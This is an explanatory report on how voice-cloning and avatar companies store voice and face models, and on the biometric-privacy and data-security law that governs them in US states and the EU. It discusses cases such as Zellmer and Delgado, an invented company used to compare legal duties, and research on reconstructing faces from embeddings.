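# Security obligations of companies that hold voice and face models of their users

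## What a company stores when it copies a voice or a face

Voice cloning software produces new speech that sounds like a particular person. Similar software produces new images and video of a particular face, and companies sell the result as an avatar or a "digital twin". Both are now ordinary consumer products. People use them to narrate videos without a microphone, to appear in videos without being filmed, or to keep speaking in their own voice after losing it to illness. The counter on *Custom Avatar Maker*, a sales page of the avatar company HeyGen, shows about 162 million avatars.

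To reproduce a person's voice or face later, a company has to store a voice or face model, which is any stored data that lets software produce new speech or images of one identifiable person. The company that stores the model is the holder, and the person whose voice or face it reproduces is the depicted person. The law requires holders to protect this data, to warn people after a breach, and to delete the data or hand it over properly when the business ends. Few court cases yet concern cloned voices or faces directly, so lawyers reason from cases about recordings, fingerprints, DNA and chat logs. How well those cases fit depends on what the holder stores.

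### Copying a voice

Most current services build on a general speech model, a neural network trained on a great deal of audio to turn text into speech in a huge range of voices. Zyphra, a San Francisco company, trained the small model described in the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026) on 6.1 million hours of speech. To clone a voice, a service makes the general model speak in that voice, usually in one of two ways.

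The quick method needs only a short recording, called the reference clip. When the customer types a sentence, the software feeds the sentence and the clip into the general model together, and the model produces the sentence in the voice of the clip. The clip steers the output without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning companies, describes its "instant" clones this way in its explainer *Voice cloning*. On its help pages, ElevenLabs asks for at least ten seconds of audio, recommends one to two minutes, and warns that more than three brings little improvement. In a system of this kind, the recording itself is the voice model, so the company must keep either the recording or something derived from it after the set-up.

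A speech system can derive several kinds of data from one recording. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes how CosyVoice 3, a widely used system, works. One network converts the reference clip into a string of codes. A language model takes the clip's transcript and the new text and writes the codes for the new speech. Another network uses those new codes, the clip's codes and spectrogram, and an embedding of the speaker to produce a new spectrogram, which is a map of which frequencies sound when. A final network, the vocoder, turns the new spectrogram into sound.

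An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording to summarise how a person sounds or looks. ZONOS3-Mini can clone a voice from a 192-number embedding alone, without the original clip. Clark and colleagues tested cloning from the clip and from the embedding in 35 languages of clean speech and 20 of speech recorded in everyday conditions. A separate speaker-recognition network scored how closely the output matched the speaker, from 0 to 100. Cloning from the embedding scored 81.2 on average, compared with 69.8 for cloning from the clip and 73.8 for genuine recordings of the speakers. The developers had used the same network as a reward in the last stage of training, which inflates the result a little, but cloning from the embedding had already reached 79.8 before that stage. The clip does carry things that the embedding drops, such as rhythm and the acoustics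 of the room.

The slower way is to train a model for one person. For its "professional" clones, ElevenLabs asks for between 30 minutes and three hours of good audio, then continues training its speech models on that audio alone, usually for three to six hours. This changes the weights, producing a set made specifically to imitate that person. The company says the result works better across emotions and styles of speech.

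Some systems combine the two methods. In *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), the Chinese AI company MiniMax describes freezing the general model and training only the speaker's embedding, starting from the one computed from the reference clip. One person's "trained model" is then a single list of numbers, so the company can serve thousands of people without storing a separate network for each. A company that promises to delete "your trained model" might therefore mean gigabytes of weights or one row in a database.

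### Copying a face

As with voices, copying a face now takes much less material from the person than it used to. Synthesia, another avatar maker, is retiring avatars that learned a person's movements from recorded footage in favour of avatars that start from a photograph, according to its help page *Personal Avatars from photo*. *VASA-3D* (2025) presents a system that builds a speaking 3D head from one photograph, where most earlier methods of that type trained on long videos. HeyGen's published research model, *TAVR*, uses short video clips of the person as references, which preserves the likeness better than a single picture does. As with quick voice clones, the approach combines a general model, in this case a video model, with some material showing the person.

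Users of everyday apps see none of this when they set up a likeness, which takes about a minute. *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (Sharma, 2026) describes the procedure in Google's Gemini app. The user looks into the phone's camera, turns their head slowly from side to side and reads out random numbers, and a few seconds later the app has an avatar with their face and voice. In Google Vids, the company's video editor, a photograph has been enough since November 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*).

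### What stays on the servers

Besides the model, the company collects proof that the person agreed to it and keeps whatever the model produces. HeyGen tells customers in *Create your own avatar* to read a unique code aloud on camera. Synthesia requires consent footage to be filmed live, not uploaded, and to include a passcode. Some services also check identity documents, often through a supplier. Entrust's *Identity Verification Services Facial Scan and Audio Recording Policy* covers photographs of the document, photos and videos of the person, and the face scans and voiceprints that Entrust extracts from them.

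The table lists what companies usually store, though few will have every item. The uses it gives are inferred from how the technology works, not from recorded thefts.

| Stored item | What a thief could do with it | What a buyer of the company could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings (the audio, photos or video the customer supplied) | Make a new clone with any cloning tool; learn whatever the person said or showed | Rebuild every model on newer technology without asking for fresh recordings |
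| Consent clips | Make a clone of face and voice together, from footage in which the person faces the camera | Prove who agreed, and to what |
| Identity documents | Impersonate the person on paper, with a matching face and voice to hand | Check customers again |
| Embeddings | Produce speech or images, given a generator that accepts them; look for the same person in other collections | Keep the service running after deleting the recordings |
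| Per-person weights | Run the best available clone, given the general model they belong to | Go on selling that clone |
| Generated output | Read the customer's scripts; use a clean sample as the reference clip for another clone | Train other models |
| Backups | All of the above, possibly including models that customers have deleted | The same |

The conditions in the embeddings row matter because a list of 192 numbers is useless without the generator it fits. A company with a proprietary generator can fairly point this out. But Zyphra has published the weights and code of ZONOS3-Mini, which generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. Someone who steals embeddings from a service built on that model can download the generator.

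Companies also keep these items for different lengths of time. Google keeps the face and voice recordings behind a YouTube avatar until the user deletes them or three years pass without use, according to its *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*. Prompts and generated clips stay with the account for up to 18 months. Under its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), HeyGen may also use people's videos and face geometry to train its general models, with consent and except for enterprise customers, so a recording can leave traces in a system that serves everyone.

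### Templates and models

Banks and phone makers have stored data about voices and faces for years, mostly as templates, which are measurements used to recognise a person. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheme for voices. At enrolment, a network converts an utterance into a list of numbers, which the system stores. When somebody later claims to be that person, the network converts a new utterance in the same way, and the system accepts the claim if the distance between the two lists is below a fixed threshold. A voice or face model produces speech or pictures instead of a yes-or-no answer.

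HeyGen checks that the person consenting is the person in the footage by comparing face geometry extracted from two recordings. It typically deletes those measurements within minutes, but it keeps the face geometry behind the avatar for as long as the avatar is active, at least under its terms for European users. Biometric laws were plainly written for data like the verification measurements. Whether the avatar's face geometry also counts as biometric data is less clear and depends on the statute.

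The technical difference between a recognition template and the data used to clone a voice is small, because a template is itself an embedding. Zyphra based the design of its cloning encoder on speaker verification work, and MiniMax notes that some rival systems reuse a verification network unchanged. MiniMax tested this on Chinese speech. Embeddings from a ready-made recognition network produced clones that resembled the speaker slightly more than those from MiniMax's own encoder (0.746 against 0.730 on a similarity scale) but were slightly harder to understand (word error rates of 1.40% against 1.25%). An embedding that one company computes to recognise a caller could therefore be used to clone the caller's voice in a system built to accept it.

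An attacker can also reconstruct a person's face from a leaked template. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) produced realistic faces from the embeddings of face-recognition systems, and other recognition systems accepted those faces more than half the time. The method worked even on systems designed to protect privacy. The test was fairly lenient, since the recognisers were set to accept about one stranger in a hundred, and the attacker also needed to be able to query the original system. Even so, a company's statement that it keeps only a mathematical representation is less reassuring than it sounds.

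### Who the holders are

Cloning services such as ElevenLabs are the clearest example of companies that store voice models. Their customers cannot download a clone as a file, so it stays in the account. ElevenLabs advises anyone who may want to recreate a clone later to keep the original audio, and warns that the second clone will sound slightly different. Avatar makers such as Synthesia and HeyGen hold faces as well as voices. Among social apps, YouTube lets people make avatars of themselves for short videos.

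Memorial services copy people so that relatives can hear them after they die. Clone U Studios, a small American firm, describes its business as "memory preservation" and lists voiceprints among the data it collects. Voice banking is for people who expect to lose their speech, for example to motor neurone disease, and record themselves while they still can. Acapela Group's my-own-voice is a long-standing example. For both groups the model may be irreplaceable because the person cannot record again, so a holder harms them by losing the data as well as by leaking it.

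Some other companies hold this material without being known for it. Under LiveKit's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects recordings uploaded to the cloning feature on its platform for software developers, along with any biometric identifiers derived from them. Kyutai, a research lab, runs a voice donation project with a *Privacy Policy* under which volunteers can agree to the release of their recordings and embeddings on the open internet, and no later security measure can take these back.

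### When the depicted person is not the customer

Many people have a model of themselves in an account that belongs to someone else. HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* describes how a customer can order an avatar of another person, who scans a QR code and records the consent clip on their own device. Synthesia lets enterprise customers send avatar requests to people who have no Synthesia account, which suits an employer who wants a presenter for training videos.

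Some people license their likeness for money. Courtney Goffney, an actress in California, licensed hers to Nuance Labs, whose avatar Emma became famous within weeks of its launch in November 2026 (Skinner, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*). Chinese platforms pay people to license their faces for AI-generated dramas, but the contracts may give them little protection once the likeness leaves the marketplace (Vargas, 2026, *AI dramas need actors*). Google's Gemini now lets users share their avatars so that others can generate images and videos that include them (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social*).

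A company may not know whose voice or face it has copied. LiveKit asks uploaders to confirm that they have the necessary permissions. ElevenLabs uses a spoken check, but concedes that it proves only that the requester was present and taking part, not that the recording is theirs. If an impostor passes the check, the company has no address at which to warn the person whose voice was copied.

### An invented company

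Parrotfield is an invented company used here to compare the legal duties. It sells subscriptions to talking avatars with cloned voices. Of its 50,000 customers, 4,000 live in Illinois, 6,000 in California, 10,000 in the European Union and 30,000 elsewhere. Each customer has made one model of their own voice and face. Parrotfield stores every kind of item in the table above, but keeps per-person weights only for customers on its most expensive plan.

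If the company's voice embeddings are the size of Zyphra's and use four bytes per number, one customer's voice takes up 768 bytes, and all 50,000 take up about 38 megabytes, roughly the size of a dozen phone photographs. The reference clips, at two minutes each in the audio format that ElevenLabs recommends, take up about 144 gigabytes. A security team that watches for unusually large transfers might notice the theft of the clips but could easily miss the theft of the embeddings.

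## When the law treats a voice or face model as biometric data

Parrotfield's voice embeddings are all the same kind of data, but their legal status depends on where each customer lives. An embedding could be biometric data, ordinary personal data, or data that a biometric statute expressly excludes. The classification matters because biometric laws add duties to ordinary privacy law, such as getting consent in advance, destroying the data by a deadline and limiting its sale.

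### The definitions

The American statute behind most lawsuits over voice and face data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* limits biometric identifiers to fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of "hand or face geometry". Biometric information is anything based on such an identifier and "used to identify an individual", however a company converts or stores it. Photographs are not identifiers, and data derived from photographs are not biometric information. The act does not define "voiceprint", as MediaPost noted in *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, and it lists voice recordings as neither protected nor excluded.

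The exclusion of photographs does not exempt every avatar made from a single picture. In Rivera v. Google (2017), a case about face recognition templates, a federal court in Illinois accepted that measurements taken from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry.

The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* uses almost the same list. Since 1 January 2026, however, its rules have not applied to the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI systems, unless a company uses the system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including content, and this definition easily covers a voice cloning service. The exemption does not mention capture,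 so the duty to get consent before capturing data arguably still applies. If a company captures data to train an AI system and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the rules on possession and destruction also apply again.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), in force since July 2025, defines a biometric identifier as data generated by measuring or analysing a person's characteristics that "can be processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying an individual", such as a voiceprint or facial template. Biometric data are identifiers that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. Photographs, voice recordings and any data generated from them do not count as "biometric data" unless they are used to identify someone, but the bill has no such exclusion for "biometric identifier". On that wording, a company holding a cloning embedding that could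 identify a user, but is not used to do so, would owe that user notice, a deletion schedule and careful storage, but would not need the separate consent that Colorado requires for biometric data.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), as reproduced in the bill *SB 1223*, defines biometric information as bodily or behavioural characteristics that a business uses or intends to use "to establish individual identity". Its examples include images of the face and voice recordings from which a faceprint or voiceprint "can be extracted". The text does not make clear whether an image or recording counts only if the business uses or intends to use it for identification, or whether it is enough that a faceprint or voiceprint could be extracted from it.

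A 2024 amendment to the same act, AB 1008, confirms that personal information, a wider category than biometric information, can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Maureen Mahoney, an official at California's privacy regulator, told its board in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) that this only restated existing law. On that view, Californians can already demand access to, or deletion of, personal information inside an AI system. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, says the amendment introduced ambiguities of its own. For a company holding clones, AB 1008 weakens any argument that model weights are mere mathematics, but it does not make personal information biometric.

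Article 4(14) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 bans the processing of biometric data only where the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and it allows exceptions such as explicit consent. Data can therefore be biometric under Article 4 and still fall outside the ban in Article 9.

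Most of these laws contain one clause about data that could identify a person and another about data that someone uses to identify a person. A recognition template falls under both clauses because it exists to identify its owner, but a voice or face model can fall under the first and not the second.

### Identifying and imitating

A cloning company has a respectable argument that biometric law does not cover its voice embeddings, because that law exists to control data that identify people. CIPL, an industry-funded privacy think tank, wrote in a 2024 policy paper that most biometric laws deal solely with establishing a person's unique identity. The company's software uses a customer's embedding to produce speech that sounds like that customer. It never compares the embedding with a stranger's recording to find out whether the stranger is the customer.

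The argument works where the statute depends on purpose. Where the statute depends on capability, the argument also needs the premise that nobody could identify Anna from the numbers even if they tried, which is hard to defend. MiniMax found that embeddings made for recognition work for cloning. Even a cloning embedding unsuited to direct comparison can identify its owner indirectly, because anyone with the generator can use the embedding to synthesize a sentence and run the audio through ordinary speaker recognition. Any voice embedding good enough for cloning would pass this test, and ZONOS3-Mini's clones did well on such a comparison.

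The claim that the company only imitates people depends on its conduct, which can change. If Parrotfield compared new sign-ups with its stored embeddings to keep out a banned user, it would be using those embeddings to identify people, and the purpose clauses would apply from that day.

The companies' best reply is that data should not count as biometric merely because software could extract a voiceprint or face template from them. Software can do that with any holiday video, so under that test every phone would be a biometric database, and Illinois would have had no reason to exclude photographs. A sensible limit would cover data that are already measurements of a voice or face, such as an embedding, but not data that someone would still have to measure, such as a holiday video. Awkwardly, this limit could exclude quick voice clones, where the reference clip serves as the model and the company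 may never store a measurement.

### Capability in the courts

The leading appeal decision, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), concerns face recognition, so it bears on cloning only by analogy. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. To suggest whom to tag, Facebook's software cropped and straightened each face and computed a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends and deleted it within a fraction of a second. Zellmer sued under BIPA. In June 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta.

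The court agreed with Zellmer that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with the company. A person whose employer or relative ordered the avatar can therefore rely on it. But Zellmer lost on the meaning of "identifier". Nelson reasoned that an identifier must identify someone, so even a scan of face geometry falls outside the act if it cannot do that. A Meta product manager had sworn that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer answered that the signature could predict age and gender, but these don't single anyone out, and the software had once matched him with a woman.

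That reasoning helps a cloning company less than the result suggests. The court approved an earlier Illinois decision about Apple's photo software, Hazlitt v. Apple (2020), under which BIPA applies if a company could identify someone from a face scan, whether or not it does. (An appeals court later vacated the Hazlitt judgment on other grounds.) The Zellmer court also limited its finding to the evidence before it. Facebook kept its face signatures only briefly, and for a non-user it had no name or template to match them with. Parrotfield keeps its embeddings for years, in accounts that contain names and payment details. It is also uncertain how far other courts will follow the decision. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute.

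Voice cases have since applied that decision's test of whether the data could identify a person. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, accused Meta of collecting her voiceprint when she used its audio features. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead. Meta objected that it held only recordings, but according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, it was enough at that stage that Meta had a patent on identifying users by voice and a privacy notice saying it might use recordings to do so. In a 2025 order on evidence in the same case, the court stressed that Zellmer had lost only after both sides had exchanged evidence about how face signatures work.

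In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta without a trial in the Delgado case. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note for employers, describes her reasoning. The test was whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, even if it never had. Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and match users by probability, which left a factual dispute for trial. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, and she declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint. Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal* (2026) reports that the company wants the Ninth Circuit to decide whether a recording is biometric merely because Meta has an unused ability to transform it into something else. The objection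 is that a test based on capability covers too much, and an appeals court's answer would directly affect reference clips.

The closest analogy to a cloning embedding comes from a case about Apple's assistant, Siri. To turn speech into text, Siri's software converts each utterance into lists of numbers called feature vectors. Like an embedding made for synthesis, these vectors are computed from a voice for a purpose other than identifying the speaker. An Illinois state court certified a class of Siri users, which allows them to sue as a group. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), the court found that the users had plausibly alleged that the vectors "are capable of identifying a speaker". It has not yet decided whether they are.

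One pending lawsuit concerns cloning itself. In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it used their published recordings to train voice-cloning products. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) responds in advance to the imitation argument by claiming that the voiceprint in such a system "is the product". The same people sued eight other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. In August, Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The plaintiffs are not customers with clones in an account, so even a win would settle the legal status of the shared model before that of a customer's own clone.

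In a California case, a judge dismissed a voiceprint suit against Meta in September 2026 on a different ground, that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, according to Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*. Customers who order a clone have usually given broad consent, so Parrotfield's terms could matter as much in California as the definition of biometric data.

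### The European opinion on trained models

European regulators have addressed cloned voices directly, though only in one example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after the Irish regulator asked when an AI model trained on personal data still counts as personal data. According to the opinion, most models are meant to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data, but some are designed to reproduce information about a person in that data, and these can never count as anonymous. The first example of such a model is a generative model that a developer has fine-tuned on one person's recordings "to mimic their voice".

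Under this opinion, per-person weights like those ElevenLabs makes for its professional clones are personal data, so the GDPR's general rules, including its security rule, apply to them. The lack of a recording in the weights does not exempt a company. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, and this reasoning also fits embeddings. It is unnecessary for quick clones, because a customer's clip is plainly information about the customer.

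The Board expressly left the special categories of Article 9 unanalysed, so its opinion does not settle whether such a model is also biometric data. A regulator could agree that a voice model is personal data and still doubt whether the ban applies. One could argue that generating speech never has unique identification as its purpose. One could also argue that a clone made to pass as a particular person, for instance in front of a bank's voice check, confirms that person's identity as Article 4(14) describes. The first argument fits the wording of Article 9 better. In the consent check, however, the company identifies someone on purpose when it compares two recordings to make sure they show the same person.

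### Five test cases

Except for the EU entry for weights trained on one person, the answers in this table are inferences from the definitions and decisions above, not rulings.

| Item | Illinois | Texas | Colorado | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw voice recording | Disputed | Not listed | Biometric only if used to identify | Biometric if used to identify; otherwise personal | Personal, not yet biometric |
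| Embedding used only for synthesis | Probably biometric | Exempt | Probably an "identifier" but not "biometric data" | Personal; biometric status doubtful | Probably biometric, probably outside Article 9 |
| Weights trained on one person | Arguable | Exempt | Arguable | Probably personal | Personal |
| Shared base model | Untested | Exempt | Doubtful | Personal if it can output personal information | Case by case |
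| Dead parent's voice | Unclear | Exempt | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

A raw recording gets the weakest biometric protection of anything a living customer supplies, although a thief can use it with any cloning tool. Its legal status can also change with how the company uses it. A consent clip that Parrotfield only stores is a recording, but it becomes part of an identification once the company compares it with the customer's other footage.

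Whether Illinois law treats an embedding used only for synthesis as biometric data depends on technical evidence. In a lawsuit, the company would have to show, as Meta did with face signatures, that the numbers cannot identify the customer. The customer's expert could compare the stored embeddings with new recordings and count the correct matches. If that test succeeded, the company could only argue that an ability it never used should not count, an argument Illston has already rejected once.

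Model weights trained on one person do not fit well into the lists of biometric data in American statutes. BIPA's drafters did not have neural networks in mind, and a company that trains directly on audio may never compute anything it would call a voiceprint. A customer could argue that the weights are a voiceprint because they record what makes one voice distinctive, but a judge could equally hold that a program for producing speech is not a "print" of anything. California's AB 1008 makes it easier to classify a model built to speak in a customer's voice as at least ordinary personal information, because the model is an AI system that outputs information about that customer.

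It is hard to prove that a shared base model stores a particular person's voice. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) allege that their voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's audio models. They treat Meta's exclusion of Illinois and Texas from its AI voice translation for Reels as a sign that it knows the law applies, but Meta could as easily be cautious about an unsettled question. A modern base model can imitate almost anyone from a short clip, including people whose voices were not in its training data, so a good imitation does not show that the model stored the voice. A fair test would have to get the model to reproduce the voice without supplying a clip. The EDPB sets a comparable standard, under which a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant.

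Memorial services mostly hold voice models of dead people, such as a customer's parent, and these are the hardest case. The GDPR does not apply to the dead, though member states may make their own rules. The definitions in Illinois's BIPA do not mention the dead, and the act lets a person's representative give the written release without saying whether an heir counts. Colorado law limits representatives to parents and guardians of minors and legal guardians of adults, so a grown child cannot consent for a dead mother. The child still has a contract with the company, and whatever the recordings reveal about the child or other living relatives remains their personal data. But biometric law may not protect anyone when it comes to the voice model itself, even though the voice can never be recorded again.

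### Rights over the use of a voice or face

Publicity rights, which let people control commercial use of their identity, and newer laws on digital replicas govern how a likeness is used, not how a company stores a voice model. In October 2026 a California judge let the former radio host David Greene pursue Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product, as Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Another Californian law, AB 2602, regulates contracts that license digital replicas of performers, and Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024) suggests that it could cover even corporate training videos. California's publicity right also lasts for 70 years after death, but only for people whose identity had commercial value when they died, which excludes most parents. A thief who copies Parrotfield's embeddings and keeps them has not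 yet used anyone's likeness. Once someone does use it, the natural defendant is the impostor, whom the victim may never find. The duty to protect the file from theft has to come from data protection and consumer law.

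## How well the models must be protected

Few laws require specific security measures. Most of the laws that apply to Parrotfield call for reasonable security, meaning protection in proportion to the sensitivity of the data and the risk. The company can choose its own measures but cannot be sure that a regulator or court will later approve of them.

### What the law requires

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk". A company has to weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be. Examples include encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore data after an incident, but none is compulsory in every case. The duty covers the loss of data as well as their disclosure, which matters to someone whose banked voice is stored in only one place. It also applies to all personal data, so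 Parrotfield cannot escape it by showing that its embeddings are not biometric. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a break-in does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate.

Section 15(e) of Illinois's BIPA, reproduced in Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022), requires a company to protect biometric data with the reasonable standard of care in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other confidential and sensitive information. The industry test is weak for voice cloning, a young business with few settled practices to compare against. The comparison with the company's own practice is clearer. BIPA's examples of confidential information include account numbers and driver's licence numbers. Suppose Parrotfield keeps its customers' licence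 scans in an encrypted store but their voice embeddings in a general database that every engineer can open. If the embeddings are biometric, as they probably are in Illinois, the company has broken the act even if no one steals them. Blank Rome (2021), a law firm, advises companies that strong security measures are persuasive evidence of compliance.

The main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which lets the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Weak security for voice models fits this test fairly well. Impersonation can lose people money and damage their reputations, customers cannot inspect a company's servers before they upload a recording, and the money saved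 on security is small compared with the possible harm.

The *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* (2023) applied section 5 to biometric data. Its definition covers photographs and voice recordings of identifiable people, as well as embeddings that could reasonably be traced to someone, so it avoids the disputes in Illinois. The FTC named fake video and audio among the dangers. It expected companies to assess foreseeable harm before collecting the data, protect it from their own staff as well as hackers, fix known weaknesses with readily available tools, and supervise suppliers rather than rely on contracts alone. A footnote adds that keeping such data indefinitely, or without a business need, increases the risk of harm.

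The FTC's 2023 biometric statement was never binding, and it has lost support. The FTC still lists it, but marks Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, who wrote it, as former commissioners. In August 2026 the agency gave up all discrimination claims under section 5 in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims*. This weakens the biometric statement's passages on software that works worse for some groups, but doesn't affect its passages on security. In September the agency's *Rescission of Policy Statement* withdrew a different document, on health apps, and cited a policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance. The FTC could easily withdraw the biometric statement too.

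Section 5 itself would remain. A review of 2025 on Mondaq says the FTC has moved away from novel theories under section 5 but remains active on data security, and the slides of Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) forecast more cross-border data-security enforcement. Treating false security claims as deceptive is not a novel theory. In a 2020 case cited in its biometric statement, the FTC accused the maker of a smart padlock of deceiving customers by calling the lock secure. It could bring a similar case against a cloning company that falsely advertises strong encryption.

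California has gone furthest in spelling out what good security involves. The state's privacy regulator requires some businesses to complete a yearly cybersecurity audit of up to 18 components (CPPA, 2026). These include encryption, log-ins that resist phishing, access limited to what each job needs, monitored logs, disposal of old data, and backups. The auditor may be an employee but cannot rely mainly on management's word, and an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that nobody tried to influence the result. Companies do not have to have all 18 components, but *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations*, by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, suggests that the list shows what the state's regulators consider reasonable.

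Many cloning companies will not have to undergo the audit. It applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and to those with revenue above a threshold (currently $26,625,000, according to Workplace Privacy Report) that handle the data of 250,000 Californians or the sensitive data of 50,000. Parrotfield has 6,000 Californian customers, far fewer than either number. The largest companies subject to the audit have until April 2028 to finish their first report, and the smallest until April 2030.

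More companies will have to write a risk assessment, because processing any sensitive personal information requires one. The CCPA would cover Parrotfield if its revenue passed the same threshold, about $530 a year from each of its 50,000 customers. The passport numbers on its identity documents would then count as sensitive, and so would the face comparison in its consent check. The voice model might not, since biometric information is sensitive under the act only when a business uses it to identify someone. A 2024 draft would also have required an assessment for training AI that could generate deepfakes, but the regulator dropped that part.

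The assessment must weigh the risks to customers against the benefits. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh the benefits. A company must complete the assessment before it launches a new product, but one that was already processing such data when the rules took effect in January 2026 has until the end of 2027.

China has more prescriptive rules for faces. Its internet regulator and police ministry issued measures on facial recognition in March 2025, which took effect that June. Companies must keep facial information on the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or another law allows it. A company that stores the facial information of 100,000 people must also register with the authorities. An inspector can check both rules without deciding what is reasonable. But the measures regulate recognition, so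 they would cover Parrotfield's consent check and not its avatars. Parrotfield generates the avatars on its own servers, but a voice model could technically stay on the customer's device, since ZONOS3-Mini runs on a phone.

### A stolen voice cannot be replaced

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information, lists three properties that a stored template should have. Irreversibility means nobody can work back from the template to the face or voice. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means a company can cancel a leaked template and issue a different one for the same person.

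Engineers can get close to all three when the purpose is recognition. A system can scramble each measurement with a secret that differs for every person and every service, store only the scrambled version, and compare new attempts in scrambled form. After a leak, the company changes the secret and enrols the person again, so the stolen template no longer matches.

A voice or face model fails the irreversibility test by design, since its function is to reproduce the person's voice or face. Two companies could keep their stored embeddings unlinkable by scrambling them differently. But anyone who can generate speech from both models could link them, because ordinary speaker recognition would show that the outputs sound like the same person.

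The failure of renewability does the most lasting harm. After a theft, Parrotfield could record Anna again, compute a new embedding and retrain its generator to reject the old one. But the thief could still use the stolen embedding to generate speech in her voice on any generator that accepted it. A replacement model must also sound like Anna to be useful to her, so it cannot make the stolen one useless.

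Biometric law already rests on the idea that people cannot replace their bodies. Illinois's legislators gave this as a reason for BIPA, contrasting biometrics with social security numbers, which people can change. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, likewise told officials in Washington state that people have little or no recourse once their template is compromised. That somewhat overstates the problem for a well-scrambled template but is accurate for a voice model.

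The leak of a voice or face model does less harm if a thief could easily have made the model from public recordings. Anyone can clone a politician from a speech on YouTube, so a thief gains almost nothing by stealing the politician's model, and a court should attribute less harm to its leak. This argument is weaker for Parrotfield's customers as a group. Many people have never published two minutes of clean speech, and a stolen customer database includes a name and an email address for every voice. Without the database, a thief would have to find and clean 50,000 recordings one at a time.

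### What a stolen embedding gives away

Template inversion means rebuilding a face or voice from its stored measurements. In the usual experiment on faces, the attacker has a leaked embedding and can submit pictures to the recognition system that made it, but cannot see the system's inner workings. Han and colleagues rebuilt faces that passed recognition more than half the time. They note that such an attacker can train the reconstruction software on public or synthetic faces, without the company's own photographs.

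Earlier reconstructions tended to fool software better than people. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods smoothed out the eyes, nose and mouth. Its method adds the missing detail using CLIP, a model that links pictures to descriptions. It achieved higher identification accuracy than previous attacks and also did better against recognition systems other than the one that had produced the embedding. *LBFTI* (2026) tries to fix the same weakness by preserving identity as a human viewer perceives it. Its experiment used embeddings of 512 numbers each from two face recognition networks, ArcFace and ElasticFace.

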